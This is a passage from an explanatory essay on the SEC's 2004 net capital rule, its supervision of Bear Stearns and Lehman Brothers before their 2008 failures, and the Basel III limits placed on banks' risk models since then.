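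The test did not apply to the big five's broker-dealers. Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth* quotes the journalist Bethany McLean, who found that 12 to 1 was an early warning level for smaller broker-dealers, whose limit was 15 to 1. The big five had used the other method, based on what customers owed them, since 1975.

Even for the smaller firms, the test did not limit leverage in the ordinary sense, because it left out large amounts of debt. Suppose a broker-dealer has $100 billion of assets and $4 billion of capital, so its leverage is 25 to 1. If $80 billion of its $96 billion of debt is secured by its securities, the test counts only the other $16 billion. If illiquid assets and haircuts reduce its net capital to $2 billion, its ratio under the test is 8 to 1, and it passes easily.

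The 30-to-1 figures also described the holding companies, which the net capital rule had never covered. The GAO confirmed that neither the holding companies nor their broker-dealers had an explicit limit on plain leverage before or after the program began. Pickard was right that the largest firms were freed from the fixed haircuts in 2004, but they had not been subject to a 12-to-1 limit.

### What happened to leverage

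The rule could still have raised leverage without removing a limit. The GAO calculated the ratio of total assets to equity from the firms' annual reports.

| Firm | 1998 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
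| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| All four plus Bear Stearns | 28.6 | 21.1 | 24.0 | 24.8 | 25.8 | 30.5 |

Three of the four firms had higher leverage in 1998, under the old rule, than in 2006. The old rule did not prevent leverage of 30 to 1. But leverage rose at all four firms between 2004 and 2007, so the comparison with 1998 doesn't show that the new rule had no effect.

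The timing gives mixed evidence on whether the rule raised leverage. According to McLean, Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch began using the new method in 2005, and the other three firms in 2006. Most of the increase in Morgan Stanley's leverage came before it switched. Lehman's leverage hardly moved until it switched, then rose by more than six points. Merrill's fell in its first year under the rule and rose by ten points in 2007. The firms had also known about the proposal since October 2003 and could have planned for it.

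Rising asset prices could also explain the rise in leverage. The GAO describes research showing that securities firms tend to borrow more when prices rise, because their measured risk falls and they expand until it returns to the level they want. They would do this under any capital rule that left them room to borrow. But a fixed haircut stays the same in a boom, whereas a deduction based on VaR shrinks as markets calm down. The 2004 rule therefore weakened a limit on this borrowing, if the limit was restraining firms in the first place.

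The firms said it was not. Officials at one firm told the GAO that they had not joined to increase leverage, although they had been able to reduce their haircuts. SEC staff said the broker-dealers generally had not used smaller haircuts to take larger positions, and that most of their leverage came from lending to customers and other well-secured business. Both groups had reason to play down the rule's effect.

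McLean adds that Bear Stearns had seven times the required net capital in 2006 and 2007, an excess of more than $3 billion. This suggests that the requirement was not limiting its borrowing. However, Bear Stearns was already using the new method by then, so smaller deductions may have produced some of the excess.

### Lo's correction and Kwak's reply

In a review of 21 books on the crisis, the economist Andrew Lo used the episode as a warning about unchecked facts. He pointed out that well-known scholars had repeated the claim about the 2004 rule, although the SEC had not changed the leverage limits and leverage had been just as high in 1998.

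James Kwak, who co-wrote one of the books Lo was reviewing, agreed that the permitted ratio had not changed but thought Lo had picked a poor example. He argued that the new method gave a broker-dealer more net capital for the same assets and debts, so its holding company could move the surplus to other subsidiaries and expand there without raising new money. The SEC had listed this among the benefits, saying that firms should be able to move capital to affiliates with higher returns. Kwak also objected to 1998 as a benchmark because it was the year of the Long-Term Capital Management crisis.

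Kwak did not know how much the rule had added to leverage, but thought it was perhaps not much. A rough calculation supports that. Suppose the five investment banks had received all $13 billion of the relief that the SEC expected for eleven firms, moved it to other subsidiaries and used it to support $325 billion of new assets, at 25 to 1. At the end of 2003 the five had about $2,027 billion of assets and $96 billion of equity, so their combined leverage would have risen from 21 to about 24.5. Their actual leverage reached 30.5 in 2007.

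Under these generous assumptions, the rule accounts for about a third of the increase. The capital relief may have exceeded $13 billion by 2007, because the firms' assets had more than doubled. But McLean reports that other parts of the rule made it harder for broker-dealers to pay the freed capital to their parent companies, and that the broker-dealers' capital before most deductions stayed stable or rose.

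Total leverage may also be the wrong measure of harm. Naked Capitalism argues that the greater danger came from securities firms holding more assets that were hard to sell and funding them with short-term loans. A firm can do this without changing its ratio of assets to equity. The old rule had discouraged such holdings inside the broker-dealer by requiring a 100% deduction for securities with no ready market, but the SEC dropped that requirement in 2004. The published leverage figures cannot show how much difference this change made, and the firms could already hold such securities in other subsidiaries.

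### The leverage limit the SEC did not set

The program gave the SEC its first chance to limit leverage at the holding companies, but the SEC chose not to. Its staff told the GAO that a plain leverage limit treats all assets as equally risky and encourages firms to move risks off their balance sheets. Both problems had already appeared under Basel I.

The Federal Reserve nevertheless used such a limit alongside its risk-based ratio for bank holding companies, and the SEC had modelled its program on the Federal Reserve's. US banking rules generally required capital of at least 3 or 4% of total assets, depending on the institution. Ignoring differences in how regulators count capital, a 4% minimum would have capped leverage at 25 to 1. Morgan Stanley would have exceeded that cap from 2004, and all four firms in the GAO's table would have exceeded it by 2007. A 3% minimum would have capped leverage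 at 33 to 1, which only Morgan Stanley would have exceeded, by a small margin in 2007.

Without a leverage limit, the SEC depended more on its ability to judge the firms' risk models. An examiner could check a fixed haircut by looking up a percentage, but checking a deduction based on VaR required deciding whether the firm had used the right data and whether its hedges would work. Pickard warned that this kind of oversight took substantial resources, "which apparently are not always available."

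## Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers under the SEC program

Pickard's doubt about resources was well founded. By 2008 the SEC had about 13 people monitoring investment banks that had together held more than $4 trillion of assets, and seven more doing inspections. A team of three monitored each firm. These staff numbers come from *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, which a senator requested after Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008.

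### How the SEC watched the firms

The monitors met each firm's risk managers every month to review its risk reports. Sirri, who directed the SEC division that ran the program, Trading and Markets, described the contact as continuous in *Testimony Concerning Lessons Learned in Risk Management Oversight at Federal Financial Regulators* (2009). His staff received some liquidity figures daily, and for much of 2007 and 2008 they often spoke to the firms' treasurers daily or weekly. But they worked at the firms' offices only in times of extreme stress.

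Before the SEC let a firm use its own risk models, inspectors were supposed to check whether the firm's risk controls worked as it had described. The SEC approved four of the five firms before the inspectors had finished. It approved Bear Stearns in November 2005, before the inspectors had sent the firm their formal list of problems. For two firms, it did not wait for a response to the list. The division told the auditors that it had discussed the problems with the firms and was comfortable with what it heard.

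In March 2007 Cox moved the inspections from a separate SEC office into the division, so that inspectors and monitors could work together. The idea was reasonable, but the division completed no inspections in the next 18 months. Old findings also got lost in the move, because the division assumed the other office would still follow them up, and the other office thought this was no longer its job. The SEC inspected risk management across Bear Stearns when the firm applied to join the program, but never did so again.

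The 2004 rule required each firm's outside auditors to report on its risk controls. The division let the firms' internal auditors do this instead, although the SEC Office of Inspector General found nothing that authorized the division to make this change. Internal auditors may know a firm better, but the change meant that a firm's own employees built its risk models, reviewed them and audited the reviews.

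### What Bear Stearns's risk models left out

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five firms, and its main business was mortgage securities. Investors demand a higher interest rate on these securities than on US government bonds, and the difference is called the credit spread. When investors get nervous, the spread widens and the securities' price falls. If the securities lose about 4% of their value for each percentage point of widening, a two-point widening costs an owner of $1 billion of them about $80 million. Bear Stearns's VaR did not capture this risk for mortgages without a guarantee from a government-backed agency, even when the borrowers had good or fairly good credit.

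Bear Stearns knew about the gap by 2005, when it showed the SEC proposed stress tests, several of which involved wider mortgage spreads. Albert Kyle, a finance professor whom the auditors hired as their expert, found no evidence that the firm ran these tests or discussed them with the SEC before 2007. The firm also had no model at first of how falling house prices and missed payments would affect spreads, so it could not have learned much from the tests.

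Bear Stearns's risk managers should have reviewed the mortgage models, but their expertise was in exotic derivatives. The department was short of staff and lost senior people just as the mortgage market turned. Kyle concluded that a review should have taken place before losses on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers who don't meet the normal standards) erupted in February 2007, and that it was still unfinished when the firm collapsed 13 months later. The people checking the models also sat at the same desk as the traders, which helped them communicate but made it harder to overrule the traders.

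The traders hedged their positions with their own models, while the VaR reported to the SEC came from the risk managers' models. According to the audit, Bear Stearns used VaR more for reporting to regulators than for managing its own risk. This went against the spirit of the Basel requirement that firms manage their risk with the same models they use for regulatory reporting, and it left Bear Stearns with little reason to correct its VaR figure. The audit also found that the risk managers sometimes struggled to explain how the firm-wide figure related to those for individual trading desks.

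Kyle had noted that Bear Stearns priced its securities more from recent trades than from models. The division rejected this one of the criticisms, replying that accounting standards prefer prices from actual trades. That is right as long as there are trades, but Kyle was worried about what would happen when trades became scarce and the firm had to rely on models that no one had properly reviewed.

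The monitors had seen most of these problems. Before recommending approval, they knew that Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings had been growing for years and had exceeded its internal limits. In the spring of 2006 they looked into trouble at one of its subsidiaries and, in Kyle's view, identified exactly the kinds of risk that became the subprime crisis less than a year later. But they did not get the firm to add a subprime collapse to its stress tests or to cut its mortgage holdings.

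Early in 2007 Bear Stearns wrote down the riskiest layers of its mortgage securities, and the monitors described a meltdown worse than the firm could have predicted. By July the damage had spread to AAA securities, and the firm reported $570 million of losses that month. Towards the end of the year it developed a scenario for a housing-led recession, but by then the securities had become so hard to sell that the scenario was useful mainly for finding hedges.

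Two hedge funds managed by Bear Stearns had collapsed in June 2007, and the firm had lent heavily to one of them against the fund's mortgage securities. Suppose it lent $1 billion against securities worth $1.1 billion, and the fund has no other assets. If the securities rise to $1.3 billion, the fund's investors keep the gain, but if they fall to $700 million, Bear Stearns loses $300 million. The firm takes the same losses as if it had bought the securities for $1 billion, without the chance of a profit, so it should hold at least as much capital against the loan as an owner would. Kyle thought Bear Stearns may have held less, and he found no sign that the SEC pressed it to hold more. The firm eventually took over much of the fund's remaining portfolio and wrote it down.

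Investors could have put pressure on Bear Stearns if they had known more about its mortgages. The SEC division that reviews companies' public filings took seven and a half months to question the firm about the subprime exposure in its 2006 annual report. Bear Stearns sent its answer more than three months late, and a second reviewer finished reading it on 2 April 2008, after the collapse. The reviewers pointed out that they had met their own deadline and handled more than 4,000 companies a year. They also did not know what the monitors had learned about Bear Stearns, because the two divisions did not share that information.

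### The run on Bear Stearns

By its own figures, which the auditors did not check, Bear Stearns stayed above the program's 10% capital standard until the end. The SEC and the British FSA had also agreed on a minimum of $5 billion in cash and easily sold securities for Bear Stearns, and $10 billion for each of the larger firms. Bear Stearns's holdings rose from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008.

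These figures were reassuring only if its secured lenders kept lending. An unsecured lender relies on the borrower's promise to repay, while a secured lender also holds securities it can sell if the borrower doesn't pay. The SEC's stress test assumed that a firm would lose all its unsecured borrowing for a year, and that secured lenders would keep lending against good securities, perhaps on worse terms.

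Suppose a firm has $10 billion of unsecured debt falling due within the year, and borrows another $50 billion overnight against $52 billion of securities. It holds $21 billion in reserve, enough to repay the unsecured debt twice over, so it passes the test. If the overnight lenders also refuse to renew, it has to repay $50 billion the next morning. Its reserve covers less than half of that, and it can raise the other $29 billion only by selling securities that day.

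The test made secured borrowing look safer than it was. If this firm replaced $8 billion of its unsecured debt with overnight secured loans, it would need to cover the loss of only $2 billion. Bear Stearns began making this kind of change in November 2006, though not necessarily because of the test. Its unsecured borrowing was becoming expensive, and the division said people in the market generally thought secured loans were more stable.

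Bear Stearns's own planners were more cautious than the SEC. Their second test tracked cash day by day for 60 days and did not assume that every secured loan would be available. They also tried to arrange credit lines that lenders could not withdraw at short notice. Supporters of delegation argue that a firm understands its own risks better than its supervisor does, and here Bear Stearns did. But the 60-day test still relied on the firm's existing credit lines, and the extra preparation did not save the firm.

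Rumours about Bear Stearns's liquidity spread in the week of 10 March 2008. Lenders refused to renew even loans secured by agency securities worth more than the loan, and hedge funds that kept cash at the firm moved it elsewhere. On Friday 14 March the Federal Reserve Bank of New York made the firm an emergency loan through JPMorgan, but it was not enough. On Sunday JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm with the Federal Reserve's support. It eventually paid $10 a share for stock that had closed at $158 in April 2007.

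Cox told the Senate that Bear Stearns had been "well-capitalized and apparently fully liquid," and the SEC maintained that it had failed for lack of liquidity, not capital. The two are hard to separate in a run. Lenders with good collateral may still not want to seize and sell it in a falling market, so they care whether the borrower has enough capital to survive. The auditors thought thin capital could well have made lenders unwilling to lend. They found no evidence that the division had pressed Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008, and the firm raised none in 2007 or 2008.

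Bond prices suggest that lenders had doubts about Bear Stearns's credit before the rumours started. The firm had recently issued a ten-year bond that paid 3.62 percentage points more than US government debt, and by March investors wanted a premium of 4.60 points. These prices can't show how much extra capital would have kept the lenders from leaving.

### The division's reply

The division called the audit "fundamentally flawed in its process, premises, analysis, and key findings." It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers or anyone who ran Bear Stearns. It also said that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff before writing and had relied on informal notes that staff had never meant as conclusions. The SEC Office of Inspector General answered that its auditors had spoken to the division's managers at least weekly for five months, had given them two drafts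 to correct and had dropped one finding. The division had also left two sets of the auditors' questions unanswered.

The complaint about the notes is partly justified. Meeting notes may record a supervisor's worry but omit the phone call that followed, so the fact that they don't mention pressure is fairly weak evidence that no one applied any. Sirri later testified that firms had often changed their risk management after his staff pointed out weaknesses, but he gave no examples. The division accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it, including one to be more sceptical of the firms' risk models.

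The division argued that every investor could see that Bear Stearns specialised in mortgages, and that the SEC should not dictate a firm's business strategy. Yet the division also said it had previously told firms to reduce exposures that were too concentrated, such as loans to particular countries. The only apparent difference is that mortgages were Bear Stearns's main business.

The auditors did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, and said they had no specific evidence that any of the failings they found had contributed to it. Their audit is therefore good evidence of how the SEC supervised the firm, but much weaker evidence that better supervision would have saved it.

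The division compared the collapse to a flood in which international standards had called for an eight-foot levee, its staff had built a ten-foot one, and the storm surge was fifteen feet. The comparison is fair to the staff, since the Basel standards had no liquidity minimum. But a firm's capital and choice of assets affect whether its lenders run, while a levee has no effect on the size of a storm. The critics of 2001 had made the same objection to risk models, which they said treated markets like the weather.

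Sirri concluded that no reserve at a parent company can withstand a full run, and that firms of this kind may need emergency loans from the government. He also said that supervisors had to know how many hard-to-sell assets a whole group held, and should test firms against extreme events as well as likely ones. In the program's defence, he pointed out that the firms' US broker-dealers stayed solvent and adequately capitalised throughout the crisis.

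The net capital rule was meant to protect broker-dealers' customers, but the program had a wider aim. In its description of the program, the SEC promised to act quickly on weaknesses that might endanger "the broader financial system." By that standard, the program had failed before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt.

### Lehman's limits

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, the largest such filing in US history, after its share price had fallen 95%, as CNNMoney (2010) reported. The court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why. He and his team interviewed more than 250 people and produced a 2,209-page report, which the court released in March 2010.

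Lehman's risk models, unlike those of UBS and Bear Stearns, apparently worked, but the firm's managers overrode them. Valukas (2010), in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, told Congress that the models measured Lehman's risk accurately and produced correct warnings that it was over its limits.

Every day Lehman calculated how much it could lose and still make a minimum profit, and compared the result with a limit for the whole firm. It had told the SEC that this limit "could not be exceeded under any circumstances." In May 2007 Lehman committed to its largest single investment, in Archstone, an owner of apartment buildings, knowing the deal would take it over the limit. Lehman raised the limit, was over it again for much of the second half of the year, and raised it again. Archstone later cost Lehman hundreds of millions of dollars in write-downs.

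Lehman had also told the SEC that its businesses were operating as if there were a limit on the size of any single deal. Managers decided in late 2006 to ignore that limit because it was losing them profitable business, and by July 2007 they had committed the firm to about 30 deals that exceeded it. That summer some executives began to worry about whether Lehman could pay for everything it had promised to buy.

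The SEC received monthly figures on all this. In October 2007 its staff learned that Lehman was more than 20% over a limit it had only recently raised. They asked only whether the breach had been reported to the right people inside the firm, and took no other action. The breach was much easier for a supervisor to judge than a VaR model. Lehman's own figures showed it breaking a promise it had made to the SEC, so the SEC did not need to decide whether Lehman's measurements were right.

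The SEC had approved Lehman's risk controls partly because of this limit, but a limit can't restrain a firm that raises it whenever it is reached. That problem remains even if, as one could say in the staff's defence, firms choose their own limits and raise them for good reasons as they grow. Valukas found no grounds for suing the managers over their decisions, but that was because they had expected the deals to make money.

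Lehman's stress tests were misleading because they left out many of its riskiest assets, including commercial property. The SEC knew about the omissions. The tests it saw put the possible loss below $4 billion in every scenario. When Lehman experimented with including the missing assets in 2008, the loss came to $9.4 billion in one scenario and $13.4 billion in another.

After Bear Stearns collapsed, the SEC and the New York Fed sent teams to work inside Lehman, and the SEC left it to the Fed to design tougher tests of whether the firm could survive a run. The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010) quotes the examiner's full report on two of these tests, "Bear Stearns" and "Bear Stearns Light," both of which Lehman failed. According to Valukas, the examiner, neither agency then directed Lehman to strengthen its liquidity.

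### The missing liquidity

Lehman announced in June 2008 that it had $45 billion of liquidity, its largest reserve ever. On 10 September it put the figure at about $41 billion. Two days later it did not have enough cash to open the following Monday. An internal document that Valukas found gives Lehman's own estimate of how much of the reserve it could readily turn into cash.

| Date in September 2008 | Assets Lehman could readily turn into cash |
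|---|---|
| 9 September | $24.7 billion |
| 10 September | $9.4 billion |
| 11 September | $7.0 billion |
| 12 September | $1.4 billion |

A run caused some of the decline, but even on 9 September about $15 billion of the reported reserve was not liquid. Lehman had pledged it to the banks that processed its trades. In June, for example, Citibank asked for a $2 billion deposit as a condition of continuing to work for Lehman. Lehman counted this money as available. It was legally free to take the deposit back, but could not do so without disrupting the business that went through Citibank.

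The SEC knew about the Citibank deposit in June and did not think it belonged in the reserve, but it did not make Lehman remove it or ask whether there were others like it. Lehman had another, of $5 billion, at JPMorgan. The New York Fed knew about that deposit by July, and by 20 August it knew that Lehman was counting nearly all of it in the reserve. Although the heads of the two agencies had signed an agreement in July to share information, the Fed did not tell the SEC about the JPMorgan deposit, and the SEC did not tell the Fed about the Citibank deposit until late August, if at all. Each agency knew about only part of the roughly $7 billion that was doubtful in Lehman's reported $40 billion reserve.

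Lehman also made its leverage look lower than it was. At the end of each quarter it borrowed cash against securities for a week or so, which is common practice, but used an accounting device called Repo 105 to record these loans as sales. This removed about $50 billion of assets from its published quarter-end balance sheet and lowered its preferred measure of leverage by almost two points, when the firm itself treated a tenth of a point as significant. The SEC did not know about the practice. Valukas found no sign that the SEC had asked the kind of basic question that might have revealed it, although its monitors had suspected in 2006 that Bear Stearns was making its balance sheet look better at the end of each quarter.

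Valukas thought it far from clear that even the most engaged regulator could have saved Lehman, but he argued that earlier action would have created more chances of an orderly end. Correcting the reserve in June, when only $2 billion was at stake, would have been embarrassing but bearable, and would have made the much larger pledges that followed difficult for Lehman to count toward it.

### Was the program too weak because it was voluntary?

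By 21 September Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and the Federal Reserve had agreed to let Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley become bank holding companies. The only firms left for the SEC to supervise under the program had another main regulator. Cox ended the program on 26 September, the day after the date on the audit. He blamed the firms' freedom to leave and said the auditors' main findings all resulted from the SEC's lack of legal authority over the holding companies.

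The gap in the law was real, and the division told the auditors that a firm's right to leave the program created tension whenever the SEC wanted to impose stricter requirements. That may be the best argument for Cox's view, because a supervisor who expects a firm to refuse a demand may never make it, leaving no refusal for auditors to find.

But firms had reasons to stay in the program. A firm that left would have gone back to fixed haircuts and, as Valukas points out, come under European supervision instead. After March 2008, it would also have had to explain to nervous lenders why it no longer wanted the SEC to supervise it. When the SEC told the remaining firms to increase their liquidity that spring, they did not leave.

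The SEC's staff also thought they had the power to intervene. In its reply to the audit, the division said it had always believed it could require a firm to raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. The SEC's lawyers later acknowledged that its staff had "broad authority" in supervising Lehman. Cox's diagnosis placed the fault with Congress rather than with the agency he had led. His successor, Mary Schapiro, had less to defend. According to Courthouse News, she told Congress in April 2010 that the program was "undermanaged," "never adequately staffed" and "flawed in its design." She added that the SEC could have pushed the limits of its authority further than it did.

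Mistaken assumptions explain Bear Stearns's last week better than firms' right to leave the program does. The SEC's liquidity test assumed that secured lenders would keep lending, and Bear Stearns would have passed the same test in a compulsory program. In his memo to the auditors, Cox said that risk models throughout US banking had left out a mortgage market collapse on this scale. The GAO likewise found that large banks and securities firms generally held more capital than the rules required before the crisis, but that the rules did not fully account for the risks of some mortgage securities.

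Wrong assumptions don't explain Lehman's failure nearly as well. By the time it failed, everyone had known for six months that secured lenders could run, the New York Fed had tested for it, and Lehman had failed the tests. Lehman's monthly reports also showed that it had breached its own limits. No one was willing to act on these breaches, or on Bear Stearns's growing mortgage holdings in 2005 and 2006. Weak supervision fits more of the record than either of the other explanations.

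Supervision was also weak at banks whose regulators had full legal powers and examiners assigned to a single bank, so the small number of staff and the SEC itself are not the whole explanation. According to *Financial Regulation* (Williams 2009), Senate testimony that drew on GAO auditors' review of examination files from a few large institutions, these regulators had also noticed many weaknesses before the crisis. Some found that a bank had never tested the assumptions in its risk models, and in at least one case they let the bank keep using them. A Federal Reserve review in 2006 found that none of the large banks it looked at had tested for events that would make them insolvent.

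The sample was small, and the GAO could not name the banks. But the regulators said they held back because the institutions were in strong financial condition at the time and their managers had presented plans to fix the problems, reasons unrelated to the regulators' legal authority.

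## Limits placed on banks' risk models since 2008

Examiners had let known weaknesses continue, so the reforms after the crisis relied less on supervisors' willingness to overrule a bank and more on minimum requirements meant to hold even if the bank's risk model was wrong. Most of these reforms are part of Basel III, which the Basel Committee agreed in stages between 2010 and 2019. Banks could still use their own risk models for loans and trading, within tighter limits.

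### Trading models

In July 2009 the Basel Committee added stressed VaR to its trading rules. A bank calculates VaR on its current positions a second time, using price moves from a twelve-month period of crisis. It then multiplies the ordinary and stressed figures by at least three each and adds the results. With multipliers of three, a bank whose ordinary VaR is $100 million and whose stressed VaR is $200 million sees its capital requirement rise from $300 million to $900 million.

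Stressed VaR addresses the calm data that made VaR so low before the crisis, but it helps much less with new products. Had it been required in 2006, UBS would probably have had to use data from an earlier crisis, in which AAA securities had barely fallen in price.

The committee's later trading-book standard, completed in 2019, replaces VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. A $100 million bond with a 1 in 500 chance of defaulting within ten days, with nothing recovered, adds almost nothing to a 99% VaR. It adds about $8 million to expected shortfall, because defaults make up 0.2 of the 2.5 percentage points in the average. In practice, the standard covers defaults with a separate one-year measure. Expected shortfall still depends on scarce data, since the worst 2.5% of a 250-day year is only about six days.

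The standard also tests each trading desk separately, so that the bank's overall results can't mask one desk's bad model. A desk may use its risk model only if it has no more than 12 breaches of its 99% VaR in a year. That limit is lenient, but a desk that exceeds it must switch to the standardized method. Under the 1996 rule, by contrast, a bank could understate its VaR by 30%, incur the full penalty and still need less capital than if its VaR had been accurate.

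In the profit-and-loss attribution test, a bank compares the daily profit or loss its risk model produces for a trading desk with the figure from the more detailed models used to value the desk's positions. If the two diverge, the risk model is probably missing something that moves prices. The test should find gaps like the one at Bear Stearns, whose VaR ignored credit spreads on many mortgages while its traders used different models. Banks must use the standard method for securitised products, such as UBS's CDOs, whatever the test results.

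These conditions may be strict enough to make banks give up on trading models. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that temporary relief in the European Union had done little to encourage banks to use them. The European Banking Authority has discussed changing the attribution test and the default measure, according to *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026).

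### The leverage ratio and the case for simple rules

Basel III's leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, which includes derivatives and some commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet. It doesn't use risk weights, so a bank can't lower the requirement by lowering its risk estimates. At the end of 2006, 3% of UBS's total assets was about CHF 70 billion, compared with about CHF 27 billion for 8% of its risk-weighted assets. The way Swiss banks counted derivatives exaggerates the difference, but the leverage ratio would still have been much harder for UBS to meet than the risk-weighted requirement. It would have constrained the American investment banks less, and most of them would have met it even in 2007.

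Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England made the best-known case for relying on such simple measures. In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), they compared the capital ratios of about 100 large banks at the end of 2006 with how the banks fared in the crisis. Banks with low ratios of capital to total assets were significantly more likely to fail, but the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets had no statistically significant relationship with failure. Haldane and Madouros argued that complicated rules fit past data closely but predict badly when data are scarce and the future is uncertain. They also pointed out that the rules had grown from 30 pages for Basel I to 616 for Basel III.

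The comparison covers only one crisis and may make the leverage ratio look better than it is. In 2006 most of these banks had to meet a risk-weighted minimum but no leverage minimum, so they had more reason to improve the appearance of their risk-weighted ratio. Banks that must meet a leverage minimum may learn to do the same with their leverage ratio, as Lehman did at the end of each quarter with Repo 105. The US version of the Basel leverage ratio makes this less effective by averaging assets over every day of the quarter.

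A leverage ratio also gives banks a reason to hold riskier assets. At 3%, $100 million of government bonds and $100 million of loans to weak companies each require $3 million of capital. A bank at the limit can earn more by selling the bonds and making the loans, as banks under Basel I did when they swapped BBB borrowers for BB ones. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) found that European banks constrained by the ratio took somewhat more risk, but that the extra capital more than offset the added risk.

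That result favours having both requirements over choosing one. The risk-weighted rule discourages a bank from filling its balance sheet with risky loans, and the leverage ratio limits the damage if the bank's risk weights are too low. It is harder to decide how high to set the leverage ratio. If it is so high that it constrains banks in normal times, low-risk business such as dealing in government bonds becomes unattractive. US regulators gave this as their reason for loosening the ratio in November 2025. The largest bank groups had needed two percentage points on top of the 3%. That addition is now half of each group's surcharge for systemic importance, and the requirement for their subsidiary banks fell from 6% to at most 4%.

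### Liquidity

Neither kind of capital ratio would have shown that Northern Rock depended on markets that could freeze. Basel III's liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. A second requirement, the net stable funding ratio, limits how much long-term lending a bank can fund with short-term borrowing.

The coverage ratio also partly corrects the SEC's assumption that secured lenders would keep lending. If the firm that borrows $50 billion overnight and has $21 billion in reserve pledges ordinary mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee, it must assume that lenders withdraw all $50 billion, and it fails the requirement. If it pledges agency securities, US rules require it to assume that they withdraw only 15%, or $7.5 billion. This is stricter than the SEC's assumption but milder than what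 happened in March 2008, when Bear Stearns's lenders refused to renew loans even against agency securities.

The withdrawal rates are regulators' estimates, and withdrawals in a run can exceed them. Depositors took $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023 and asked for another $100 billion the next day. US regulators had exempted banks of its type from the full ratio, but few liquidity rules assume withdrawals anywhere near that fast.

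### Operational risk

Basel II let banks use their own models to set capital for losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. The models were meant to estimate a once-in-a-thousand-years loss, but the banks had perhaps ten years of records. A single event can cause a loss larger than everything in those records. In 2014, Bank of America agreed to pay $16.65 billion to settle US claims, mainly about its mortgage securities.

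In 2017 the committee replaced internal models for this purpose with a formula based mostly on a bank's income. The requirement is 12% of the first €1 billion of a measure called the business indicator, 15% of the part from €1 billion to €30 billion, and 18% of the rest. A bank with an indicator of €10 billion therefore needs €1.47 billion. The committee's version also adjusts for a bank's past losses, but countries can leave that out, and the EU and Britain did. Banks there can't reduce their requirement by using an optimistic model or by preventing fraud.

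### The output floor

For loans, the committee kept internal models but limited what a bank can gain from them. A bank can no longer estimate its own loss given default for large companies or other banks, and it can't use a probability of default below 0.05% for any company. The output floor also prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

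If a bank's risk models produce risk-weighted assets of 50 and the standard method produces 100, the bank must use 72.5. At 8%, its capital requirement rises from 4 to 5.8. Reducing the models' figure from 50 to 40 would not lower that requirement. A bank whose models produce 85 can still lower its requirement by reducing its risk estimates, but only until the models' figure reaches 72.5.

Because the floor applies to the bank's total, a bank can use a low estimate for one group of loans without triggering the floor if another group has high risk weights. This matters because, in the German evidence, banks understated default risk most on their safest loans. The table applies those figures to a bank that lends equal amounts to each of the four groups of borrowers. It assumes all the borrowers are companies without a credit rating, which have a standard risk weight of 100%.

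| Reported PD | Capital per €100, using reported PDs | Capital per €100, using actual defaults | 72.5% of the standard €8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | €1.90 | €6.10 | €5.80 |
| 0.12 to 0.39% | €3.90 | €7.80 | €5.80 |
| 0.39 to 1.14% | €6.70 | €9.40 | €5.80 |
| Above 1.14% | €13.50 | €14.30 | €5.80 |
| Whole bank | €6.50 | €9.40 | €5.80 |

If applied to the safest group alone, the floor would nearly correct the error. But this bank's total is already €6.50, so the floor has no effect, even though the bank would need €9.40 based on actual defaults. The floor works best on banks with mostly low-risk loans, such as mortgage lenders. These banks are also the most likely to have low risk weights for good reasons, and once the floor constrains them, they regain the old incentive to seek the riskiest borrowers within each standard class.

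Another weakness of the EU's version is that a bank's own estimates can lower the floor, which is supposed to protect against bad estimates. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor may give an unrated company a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% if it estimates the company's PD at 0.5% or less. For a €100 million loan, this lowers the floor from €5.8 million of capital to about €3.8 million.

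### The European Central Bank's inspections

A regulator can also let banks keep their risk models and inspect those models properly. The European Central Bank (ECB), which took over supervision of the largest euro-area banks in 2014, spent about five years on its Targeted Review of Internal Models. It carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and published the results in April 2021. Inspectors recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings, many of them in how banks estimated the probability of default and the loss given default. The corrections raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models inspected. At the minimum capital ratio of 8%, banks need about €22 billion of capital to cover that increase.

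The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models once they had fixed the problems. The review is better evidence that the models were flawed than that banks had skewed them to lower their capital requirements. Supervisors usually respond to a doubtful model by adding a margin of caution, which raises the requirement whatever caused the doubt. Corrections could therefore mostly raise requirements even if the errors were honest and some had made risk weights too high.

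The review also shows that a well-staffed supervisor can find and correct thousands of faults, which the SEC's 13 monitors could not have done. But the review took a huge effort and came years after most of the models were approved.

### Stress tests with the supervisor's own models

Bear Stearns's and Lehman's stress tests left out many of the assets that mattered most. In the United States, the Federal Reserve took over stress testing. In early 2009 it ran the same test on the 19 largest bank groups and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. It has since built its own models to estimate each bank's losses from detailed data the bank submits. European and British supervisors rely more on banks' own calculations, which they check and constrain.

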